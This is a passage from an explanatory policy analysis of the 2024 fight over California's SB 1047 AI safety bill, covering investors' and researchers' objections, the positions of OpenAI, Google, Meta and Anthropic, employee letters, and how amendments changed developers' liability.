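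Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, hosted on the campaign site SafeSecureAI (2024). He complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with the fullest statement of the investors' case, signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. On 12 September the National Venture Capital Association, which represents hundreds of firms, asked Newsom to veto the bill (NVCA, 2024).

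Several prominent researchers also opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known as the "godmother of AI", wrote an article against it in August, and Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress sided with her (Fortune, 2024). Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that there were "sensible proposals for AI regulations" but this was not one of them. *The brewing storm over California’s AI bill* (Albergotti, 2024) quoted a tweet by Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, that read "Pause AI … legislation", a joke about an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. The critics also included Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, and Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai and Answer.AI, who warned of "undue burdens on AI development".

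The opponents made three separate arguments: that the law should regulate how people use AI models rather than the models themselves, that liability for other people's conduct would end open-weight releases, and that the catastrophes the bill aimed to prevent were speculative. Several critics accepted one of these arguments and rejected the others.

### Uses or models

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said there should be "zero liability at the model layer". He thought of models as neutral tools, like databases, and wanted the law to pursue the people who misused them. He said that holding a developer responsible for a modified model was like blaming a carmaker for every accident in a car that the driver had altered.

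Ramaswamy made this argument in legal terms, saying that a special law about AI would add little because federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Regulators had traditionally left technology companies free to research and publish until a product reached consumers, and Andreessen Horowitz credited American success partly to that freedom. Even under strict product liability, a company is liable only once it has sold or distributed a defective product.

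Some opponents described the rules they would prefer. Ng told Goldman that he would love to see regulations against non-consensual deepfake pornography. Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the start-up Kentaurus AI, suggested first regulating autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and scams that clone a relative's voice. Wiener replied that other bills before the Legislature dealt with such problems, and that "you can't do everything in one bill."

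These examples favour rules on uses because each involves a recognisable activity that the state can ban or license. Such rules are less helpful against someone planning a biological attack, who is already willing to break the law. The academics who supported SB 1047 had raised this problem. Criminal law does not solve it either, because it punishes the attacker, usually after the attack, and does not address whether a supplier was careless.

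The opponents replied, reasonably, that a supplier often cannot recognise misuse. Ball gave an example in a newspaper article, which Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quoted. A hacker with poor English writes malicious code to attack a wastewater plant and asks a chatbot only for a professional-sounding email, supposedly from the plant's IT director, to trick staff into giving up their passwords. The developer cannot tell this from an ordinary request. Under the June text, the email might have counted as "enabling" a cyberattack if the attack caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The August text made Ball's example much weaker, because it counted a cyberattack only if the model conducted it or provided "precise instructions" for it.

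Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype who supported the bill, answered Li by comparing AI with medicines, aircraft and cars, whose makers must meet safety standards (Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*). The comparison is imperfect because a drug company tests a medicine for a particular disease, while a general-purpose model has no single use to test for. SB 1047 dealt with this by listing a few extreme harms and requiring tests only for those. That was much more manageable than predicting every use, which Li said the bill would require, but it still meant regulating the model.

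### The case for open weights

In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm …*, Li (2024) argued that SB 1047 would do the most damage to universities, the public sector and small companies, which already had the least and relied on models that others had trained and published. She wrote that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold its original developer liable as well as the culprit. Developers would respond by pulling back, and students would lose the models they learned on.

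The best version of the "Little Tech" argument is that a rule can hurt start-ups it does not apply to, if it leads a large company to stop giving away the model they build on. Meta had threatened to do this with its Llama models, according to The Markup. Wiener repeatedly pointed out that few start-ups would ever spend $100 million on training a model, but that does not address this indirect harm.

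Midha argued that modern AI exists because of openness. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and OpenAI built on it. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that publishing a model's weights lets outsiders find its vulnerabilities, which improves the security of both open and closed models.

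Stoica told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six open models already came from China, according to Chatbot Arena, a ranking method he had helped devise. California never adopted the bill, and by late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese anyway. This shows that American open models could lose their lead without SB 1047, though it doesn't refute his prediction about what would happen if the bill became law.

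### A stranger with a million dollars

Suppose a company trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, at a cost just above $100 million, and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads them and spends $1 million fine-tuning the model to remove its safeguards and improve its knowledge of pathogens. The stranger then uses it to make a biological weapon that causes mass casualties. At the company's price for computing power, $1 million buys about 10^24 operations, which is one percent of the original training run and about a thirtieth of the bill's fine-tuning threshold.

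| | June text | August text |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's duties under the bill | None | None |
| Legal status of the modified copy | Covered model derivative | Literally outside the definition of a derivative |
| What the company owed before release | "Reasonable assurance" in its protocol, and reasonable safeguards | Reasonable care |
| Required link between model and harm | Caused or enabled | Caused or materially enabled |
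| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10 percent of development cost, excluding labour | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power |
| Duty to shut down the stranger's copy | None | None |

SB 1047 placed its duties on developers, and someone who spent $1 million on fine-tuning was not a developer in either version of the bill. That person would still have been subject to criminal law and to lawsuits from victims. The sponsors stressed in SafeSecureAI's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who fine-tuned a covered model for less than $10 million had no obligations under the bill.

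Under the June text, the company's duties extended to the modified copy. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative could cause or enable a critical harm. The attack alone would not have made the company liable. The Attorney General would have had to show that the company had broken one of its duties, for example by never testing what cheap fine-tuning could do or by ignoring the results. A court could then have fined the company, awarded damages to victims and ordered it to delete the model.

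The August text would have made the case harder to predict. The company could have argued that it was not responsible for the modified copy, because of the drafting gap in the definition of a derivative. The Attorney General could reasonably have replied that the company had still released the original covered model, and that the bill required its protocol to explain how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications", a term that included both fine-tuning and removing safeguards. A court would then have had to decide whether the original model "materially enabled" the attack or whether the dangerous knowledge came from the stranger's own data. If the company had lost, it would have faced a fine of up to about $10 million and damages with no such limit.

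Neither the June nor the August version of the bill required a developer to shut down copies of a model that other people had downloaded. The August text limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The June text applied those words only to derivatives, but it counted unmodified copies as derivatives, so it excluded downloaded copies too. The cloud companies' shutdown duty would not have applied to someone spending $1 million either, because that amount buys far too little computing power to train a covered model.

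The real threat to open weights was therefore the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a company's tests had shown that $1 million of fine-tuning could turn its model into a competent guide to making pathogens, the company could not lawfully have published the weights. It might still have been allowed to offer the same model through its own servers, where it could monitor users and withdraw access. Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill favoured closed models in this sense. The bill's supporters could reply that it only reflected a difference in danger, since a company cannot take back a model once it has published the weights.

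For models whose tests found nothing alarming, the bill required paperwork and an audit but allowed release. Models with less clear results were harder, because nobody could be sure what a determined outsider might achieve with them. The Assembly committee had doubted that a company could guarantee the safety of every possible fine-tune, and a cautious legal department might have kept the weights private. The August change to a reasonable care standard reduced this problem by requiring sensible precautions rather than a guarantee. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation had warned of "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". He was right that the bill set no end date for a developer's responsibility, but neither version made developers liable for every adversarial re-training.

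### Two replies

Lessig, one of the four professors who had written to Newsom, thought the bill would make open models safer and more popular. His argument is plausible for businesses that cannot test a downloaded model themselves and would be reassured by a published protocol and an outside audit. But many people were already using open models without that reassurance. The Markup reported that Llama had more than 300 million downloads by August 2024. Lessig's argument also applies only to models that developers would still have released under the bill.

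The other reply was that developers already had to take reasonable care. Wiener told the two investment firms that anyone harmed by a model, large or small, could sue its developer under existing law, while only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI policy blogger, noted in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill's August text used "the default standard in common law".

Andreessen Horowitz disagreed that existing liability was so broad. It pointed out that contracts govern most uses of software, and that Californian courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses when a contract covers them. That rule would do little to protect a developer after a critical harm, because the losses of people killed or injured are not purely financial, and those people have usually signed no contract with the developer. A better objection is that courts do not always hold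 a supplier responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime. SB 1047 would have specified the developer's duty to guard against some of those crimes.

Wiener also exaggerated when he called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law". The bill covered fewer models and gave fewer people the right to sue. But negligence law mostly compensates victims after an injury, while SB 1047 would have required written plans, tests and reports even if nothing went wrong.

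### Prison, kill switches and other disputed claims

The founders' letter falsely said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In late June, the bill did require companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. But perjury means deliberately stating something one knows to be false, so a developer could not commit it simply by failing to foresee a misuse. The version in print when the Assembly committee met on 18 June also protected developers who made a good-faith error in claiming an exemption, provided that they reported it and stopped using the model until they complied.

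Midha had been more careful on 19 June, when he said that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator could lead to jail for perjury. That was accurate if the misrepresentation was deliberate. He also said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" be used for hazardous purposes, which was wrong. The bill required reasonable assurance and specified that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

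In August, Andreessen Horowitz made the strongest argument about perjury. The firm said executives would have to swear to vague judgements about the size of possible harms and the chance that their precautions would fail. An honest executive might fear that a prosecutor would later call an omission a lie. Lawyers would respond by listing every conceivable risk, which would make the statements less informative. Albergotti thought a well-meaning executive could in theory go to prison, but that this was unlikely. The August amendments removed perjury from the bill, and with it the last basis for the claim that executives could go to prison. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explained that only civil violations remained.

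Li's claim about the "kill switch" was also wrong. On 6 August she wrote that all models above the threshold would need one, and that programmers would hesitate to build on downloaded models for fear that someone would delete them. Seven weeks earlier, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had told the open-source community it could "rest easy" because downloaded models would contain no such switch. The committee's amendments allowed developers to build the shutdown into the hardware that ran a model. Andreessen Horowitz had a somewhat better case because it noticed that the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives. It overlooked that a downloaded copy was itself a derivative, but the wording was confusing, and Wiener changed it later that month. The firm was also right that businesses could lose access to a model if a court ordered its developer to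 shut it down, though this would have affected only customers who used the model on the developer's servers, not those who had their own copies.

Andreessen Horowitz made some plain mistakes about who the bill covered. It wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, although only substantial fine-tuning made someone a developer. It counted at least three existing models above the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4. But that threshold was for fine-tuning a covered model, and the developers of these models had trained them from scratch. It also argued that start-ups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training, which is different from spending $100 million on computing power for one model. It correctly complained that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and the August amendments fixed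 that.

Li accepted that academic models were below the threshold, but feared the bill would cover them if governments invested more in university research. SB 1047 applied to individuals, companies and other "nongovernmental" organisations, which arguably excluded public universities such as Berkeley. Private universities such as Stanford could not have made that argument. Jernite, the Hugging Face researcher, had a similar concern about models trained by philanthropic groups or coalitions of researchers.

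In the letter accusing his opponents of inaccuracy, Wiener wrongly said that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill's June text let courts act on an imminent threat, and its provision on fines did not mention harm.

The two sides also disagreed about whether companies could avoid the bill by leaving California. Y Combinator wrote in its letter that firms elsewhere would not bear the bill's burden. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, like California's privacy law. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the text contained no such condition, and the final version did not add one, so the courts would probably have had to decide. The firm argued both that developers could avoid the law by moving and that the law placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. Lawyers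 can argue both, but the first argument weakens the second, because a law that companies could easily avoid by moving would have burdened business in other states less.

### Who denied the danger

Midha called the safety concerns "largely science fiction" and thought it highly unlikely that models would go rogue and build weapons. He conceded that AI might let criminals attack faster and on a larger scale, but said they would use familiar methods, such as phishing and deepfakes. He wanted the government to invest in defensive AI. His argument about rogue models did not address most of the bill, because three of its four kinds of critical harm could involve a human attacker. A familiar type of cyberattack can also cause unprecedented damage if it is large enough.

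LeCun had for years ridiculed the idea that AI threatened humanity. Ng was also a long-standing sceptic, who in 2015 compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was milder in his comments to Goldman, saying that technologists were working hard to understand which applications might be harmful and that he welcomed government funding for that work.

Other opponents did not deny the danger. Jernite agreed with the bill's purpose but objected to its drafting. Stoica's prediction was about competition with China and did not depend on his view of catastrophic risk. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also opposed the bill. Its policy analyst Joel Burke told Albergotti that the "scary scenario" was an effect that neither the bill's authors nor the community wanted. Even at Andreessen Horowitz, the chief legal officer, Ramaswamy, took a different tone.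 He called protecting Californians "a laudable goal" and argued that existing law already covered the risks, without calling them fiction.

Li is harder to classify. She wrote that SB 1047 would fail to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve" and that she was "not anti-AI governance", which puts her among those who objected only to the remedy. But the bill was not written to solve the harms she named, which were bias and deepfakes. Marcus complained that she offered no concrete alternative for dealing with mass casualties or large cyberattacks, and Wiener made the same complaint about the two investment firms. The challenge is fair to critics who accept that catastrophe is possible, but Midha could answer that the problem did not exist.

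### Conflicts of interest

Supporters of the bill said the investors were protecting their money. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety predicted that venture capitalists would oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, and presented this as a reason to trust its knowledge of the industry. Martin Casado, who led the firm's AI investing, denied that the opposition was narrow and pointed to critics in universities and public life.

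Li, one of those critics, also had a business interest. She had co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune described her as a computer scientist and "the Godmother of AI" but didn't mention the company. It should have disclosed the connection, especially as her article presented the bill as a threat to small developers. The connection doesn't show that her investors shaped her views. In the article, she also called for more public investment in AI research and wrote that she had pressed President Biden for a "moonshot mentality" on AI education and research. Marcus disagreed with nearly every point she made, but wrote that he was sure she had argued in good faith.

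Hendrycks's critics objected that Gray Swan, a company in which he held shares, could profit from the new demand for audits while the advocacy arm of his organisation, the Center for AI Safety, was sponsoring the bill. He gave up the shares and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. Critics of the safety movement also objected to its ideology. The Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism (EA). Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" when someone posted a list of the bill's supporters with links to EA.

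## OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the employees who disagreed with them

Most of the large companies sided with the investors, who had presented themselves as defenders of small companies against large ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote to California politicians to criticise SB 1047. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote to Newsom to support the bill, some of them openly disagreeing with their employers.

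### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI took no public position on the bill until mid-August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, after Wiener had made the concessions that won over Anthropic. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing advanced models safely but argued that the federal government should regulate them.

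Kwon's main argument was about national security. He wrote that federal bodies such as the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies were best placed to manage the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He thought every agency would be weaker if states competed with these bodies for a small number of experts. He also warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that policy on open models was tied to export controls, which are a federal matter.

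Kwon's point about expertise has some force, because testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may require secret knowledge that a state lacks. But SB 1047 left the testing to developers and did not stop federal agencies from doing their own. The August amendments had removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have needed many of the specialists he was worried about.

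Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He said one would give legal backing to the new US AI Safety Institute, one would widen researchers' access to computing, and one would fund AI education. None of these aims involves requiring developers to test their models or pay for a catastrophe. He also pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, as the Republican platform had promised.

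Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to California's Attorney General and Board of Frontier Models overseeing weapons risks but did not name a test, report or safeguard that he thought unreasonable. Wiener repeated that the bill only held large developers to their existing promises (The Verge, *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*). He agreed that Congress would be the better place to regulate AI, but said that it had "a very poor record" on technology (Hetzner, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, 2024).

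OpenAI supported some state legislation. In his letter, Kwon left deepfakes, bias in hiring and the construction of data centres to the states. In the same month OpenAI backed AB 3211, a California bill that would have required labels on AI-generated content. Companies outside California would also have had to comply to serve Californian users, so the complaint about a patchwork of state laws applied to this bill as well.

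### What Altman had said before

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in early 2023 that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us." That May he asked Congress to regulate AI and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, a stricter requirement than any in SB 1047. Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

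Someone can fear extinction from AI and still think a particular state law is a bad remedy, and both Altman in 2023 and Kwon in 2024 wanted federal rules. But Fortune reported in July 2024 that Congress had mostly given up on acting before the November elections. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, asked Kwon to list the specific rules OpenAI wanted to be bound by. The August letter contains no such list, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI would have accepted the same duties in a federal law.

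Google faced a similar question because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also signed the extinction statement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not sign it.

### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment," according to The Markup. The company's formal position in early July was "oppose unless amended."

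Rob Sherman, a vice president and deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, sent the company's letter in late June. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), an edition of Politico's California newsletter, described it as Meta's first statement on state-level AI regulation. Sherman wrote that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI and would make developers liable for events they were not equipped to prevent. He also warned that it threatened open models and predicted that start-ups would have only a handful of models to choose from.

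He also accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The complaint was reasonable, because there was no agreed way to test a model for catastrophic risks. But Meta had joined the Seoul pledge on testing a month earlier, so it was evidently willing to work without settled standards when there was no legal penalty for getting them wrong.

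Accounts of Microsoft's position differ. In a passage on the industry's opposition, The Markup included Microsoft among the companies that had sent legislators lengthy letters about the bill. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Both accounts can be true, since a company can ask for extensive changes to a bill without formally opposing it. Microsoft had also asked for regulation before. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, its president, Smith (2023), told a Senate subcommittee about "the critical role legislation must play" in overseeing AI.

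### Saunders and Kokotajlo answer their old employer

The day after Kwon's letter, two former OpenAI employees wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the Legislature. William Saunders had worked on the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo on policy. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that they had joined the company to make its systems safe and resigned because they no longer trusted it to do so. They were "disappointed but not surprised" by its opposition to SB 1047.

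They responded to the argument for leaving regulation to Congress by pointing out that congressional leaders had said they would not pass meaningful AI regulation, so waiting could mean going without it. If Congress changed its mind, it could still override California's law. They also dismissed the warning that developers would leave the state, because OpenAI had said something similar about the European Union's AI Act and then stayed in Europe.

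In substance, they accused Altman of calling for regulation until it was actually on the table and then opposing it. His promise to "aggressively support all regulation", which they quoted without a date, is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from an email he sent to Elon Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed. His testimony to Congress is much better evidence of what he asked for as the head of a leading AI company.

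The rest of the letter was about OpenAI's conduct. Departing staff had risked losing equity worth millions of dollars unless they gave up the right to criticise the company. OpenAI told The Markup that it had since removed those terms and that its policy protected employees' right to raise concerns. Saunders and Kokotajlo thought employees would be the first to know if a developer did something seriously unsafe. Existing law mostly protected people who reported crimes or other violations, but much of what worried Saunders and Kokotajlo was legal. The Assembly privacy committee had strengthened the bill's whistleblower provisions in June, and the large companies said little about them in their letters.

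Kokotajlo also told The Markup that SB 1047 would have prevented a safety violation he said he had witnessed in 2022, or led an employee to report it promptly. Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model, GPT-4 according to the two men's letter, without the required internal approval. The bill probably would not have applied, because GPT-4 was almost certainly too small and the whistleblower protections for smaller models covered only employees with good reason to fear a critical harm. The episode still supports his broader point that a company under commercial pressure may ignore its own procedures.

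### The employees' letter

On 9 September a much larger group published a statement supporting the bill. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 current and former employees of AI companies, while Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported about 120. They came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Musk's xAI.

The signatories wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards. The claim about feasibility was probably more useful to Newsom, because many outsiders had already warned him of catastrophe, but the signatories knew from experience what testing a model involved.

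| Signatories | Number |
|---|---|
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 19 |
| Current OpenAI employees | 15 |
| Current Meta employees | 3 |
| Others, including former employees, Anthropic and xAI staff and anonymous signatories | 76 |

About a third of the 113 signatories therefore worked for companies that opposed the bill. Neither Axios nor Tech.co explained how the organisers checked the signatures, an omission that matters most for the anonymous ones.

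The best-known signatories risked less by signing. Hinton had left Google in 2023. Jan Leike, who once co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, had moved to Anthropic, which another signatory, Chris Olah, had co-founded. Saunders and Kokotajlo had already broken with OpenAI. Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, had endorsed the bill two weeks earlier.

The dissenters were a small share of the workforce. OpenAI's 15 were just under 1 percent of its roughly 1,700 employees at the time. Google DeepMind had well over 2,000 employees, so its 19 were also below 1 percent. Meta's three were about one in 24,000 of its employees, most of whom did not work on AI.

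These figures are weak evidence of what employees who didn't sign thought. Some probably agreed with the letter but were afraid to sign it, particularly at a company that had recently threatened people's equity, and others probably opposed the bill or ignored it. A researcher at one leading company told Lovely that colleagues in safety "seem broadly supportive" of SB 1047, but safety teams are a small and unusual part of any AI company.

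Public dissent later became much less risky. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. About ten times as many employees signed it as had supported SB 1047. But the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so employees who signed were often agreeing with their companies' leaders.

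### Elon Musk

Musk announced his support for the bill on 26 August, two days before the Assembly vote. He described the decision as "a tough call" that would "make some people upset", but thought California should probably pass the bill because governments regulate any product that might endanger the public. He wrote that he had favoured regulating AI for more than 20 years. He had helped to found OpenAI in 2015, partly out of fear of what AI might do. He had no obvious personal reason to help Wiener, whom he had publicly insulted.

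Musk had mixed business interests in the bill. He had founded xAI in 2023 and had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis that could train a model above the bill's thresholds, so his own company would probably have had to meet the duties he was supporting. xAI was also newer than its rivals and had less experience of safety testing.

On the other hand, a law that slowed the leading developers might have helped xAI catch up. Musk had fallen out with Altman and sued OpenAI twice. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz suggested another motive, joking that Musk had moved out of California and then backed a law to hurt it. But xAI was still based there. Any advantage to xAI would also have been uncertain, since the bill applied equally to every developer of a covered model. Musk's long record of warning about AI is a simpler explanation, though he may also have had a commercial motive.

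### Did the large developers want the bill?

Opponents often accused the large developers of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to serve their own interests. They reasoned that OpenAI and its peers could afford lawyers and auditors, and so would welcome rules that burdened smaller competitors. Altman's appeal to Congress in 2023 had raised this suspicion. According to Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented SB 1047 as a ploy by market leaders to protect their position.

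The public record looks very different:

| Company | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed |
| Google | Opposed unless amended |
| Meta | Listed as having "concerns"; its letter was strongly critical |
| IBM | Opposed |
| Microsoft | Officially neutral; preferred a national law |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after the August amendments |
| xAI | Supported by its owner, Musk |

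Apple, Amazon and most of the companies in the table also belonged to trade groups that lobbied against the bill, such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress. Membership alone proves little, as Transformer acknowledged, because a company need not agree with everything its trade group does. But as early as March, Chamber of Progress (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill "will limit competition". Meta, one of the few companies rich enough to train a covered model, also warned that start-ups would suffer. It would have been strange for the companies to draw legislators' attention to weaker competition if they had expected to profit from it.

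Some smaller companies also supported SB 1047, including Imbue, Magic.dev and Notion, according to a release that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action published on the day of the veto. Imbue expected that it might one day train a covered model, so the bill could have applied to it as well as to its larger rivals. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI and would have shared in its gains if the bill had entrenched it, although Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in many companies that might have lost.

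OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which refutes the claim that large developers as a group wanted the bill in order to burden their rivals. The bill could still have hurt competition, because a law can protect established companies even if they opposed it. Writing a protocol and hiring an auditor would have cost a newcomer and Google about the same, though any newcomer covered by the bill would already have spent over $100 million on training. The companies' opposition is also not evidence for or against the separate fear that developers would stop releasing open models.

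A narrower version of the charge could still be true of Anthropic or xAI, which might each have expected to cope with the rules better than their competitors. Large companies may also want different regulation, such as the licences Altman proposed, which could have kept out rivals more effectively than Wiener's bill.

OpenAI's later lobbying gives some support to both sides. In an August 2025 letter about California's AI policy, OpenAI (2025) urged the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies were "in a better position to bear", the opposite of what the capture theory predicts. It also wanted California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have given companies a say in which rules applied to them without placing any new burden on their smaller rivals.

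## Anthropic's qualified position

Anthropic wrote two letters about SB 1047 and never formally endorsed the bill. It sent the first on 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. In it Anthropic (2024) wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form" but would support it if the Legislature made a long list of changes. Wiener accepted many of them. On 21 August Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024).

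Anthropic, unlike the investors, accepted that catastrophe was a real danger and that companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent it. It was also willing to let California make the law, which OpenAI was not. Its July letter discussed what kind of law California should make.

### The July proposal

At that point the bill required a developer's safety and security protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and the state could sue over a poor protocol before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted to replace most of this pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. Any company that trained a model costing more than $100 million would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. Before a disaster, the state could act only if a company had no protocol, failed to follow it, lied about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a disaster, a developer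 would share the liability if its protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm. This would apply even if a criminal had used the model to cause the harm.

Suppose a company never tests whether its model can help people attack a power grid, although all its competitors do. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sued as soon as the omission became known. Anthropic's proposal would have let the company skip the test, but if someone then used the model to black out a city, the omission would have counted against the company in court.

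Anthropic based its position on its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting a Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan of the kind the bill required, which the company had adopted less than a year earlier. When it first applied the policy to a product launch, it found many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a new agency that had never built a frontier model could easily choose the wrong precautions and then enforce them. This is a good argument against detailed rules but a weaker one against checking protocols at all, because a regulator that does not know which tests are best can still recognise a company that has run none.

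Deterrence also required a justification for holding developers liable for other people's crimes. Anthropic gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts would not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which "realistically has no ability to prevent this misuse", but a model's developer can train the model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers had a duty to investigate how people might use their models to cause a catastrophe, and to take reasonable measures to prevent it.

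This was a direct answer to Midha, who had compared developers to carmakers and wanted them to face no liability. It works best for models that run on the developer's own servers, because other people can cheaply fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its refusals.

### Where deterrence fails

A contributor to the online forum LessWrong went through the letter point by point in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. The writer thought the proposal would remove the bill's main powers to intervene before a catastrophe, though the government might also have used those powers to impose unjustified costs. Under the proposal, courts rather than the Frontier Model Division would have judged whether a protocol was good enough. The writer thought courts were less likely than an agency to fall under the industry's influence but almost certain to lack technical experts.

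One reader replied that a developer worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of liability gives it a good reason to be careful. But if its model contributes to $400 billion of damage, it can pay only an eightieth of the cost. A company's expected loss is at most the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage or the company's worth, whichever is smaller. Deterrence is therefore weakest against the largest disasters, which were the main reason for the bill.

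One reader concluded that the law should penalise dangerous conduct itself, as it does at nuclear power plants. Another reader suggested compulsory insurance, which could work if insurers charged careless developers more. Amodei mentioned insurance in August as a possible way to strengthen incentives, but Anthropic had not asked for it in July.

Anthropic hoped its approach would also appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could skip precautions against dangers they did not believe in, "at their own peril". But much of the peril would fall on other people. If a company wrongly dismissed the risk of a biological attack, members of the public would die, and the company might go bankrupt.

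### What the Legislature accepted

The table compares the July requests with the final text from the California Legislature.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let a state agency only raise the thresholds for covered models | Division abolished, but the Government Operations Agency updates the compute thresholds, issues guidance and sets binding rules for audits | Partly adopted |
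| Before harm, act only on missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Fines on developers generally require harm or an imminent risk, but injunctions are available for any violation | Partly adopted |
| Consider the protocol's quality when judging reasonable care | Included | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed | Adopted |
| Remove uniform pricing | Removed | Adopted |
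| Remove customer identification by cloud companies | Kept | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Also protects reports of an unreasonable risk when nobody has broken the law | Refused |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Contractors stay, but can use the developer's internal complaints process | Partly adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | Refused |
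| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Included, with a copy to the Attorney General | Adopted |
| Demand less precise and repeatable testing plans | Developers record specific tests before release, not before training, but outsiders must be able to repeat them | Partly adopted |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the developer has assessed it | Reasonable evaluation is exempt | Adopted |
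| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | More than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Partly adopted |
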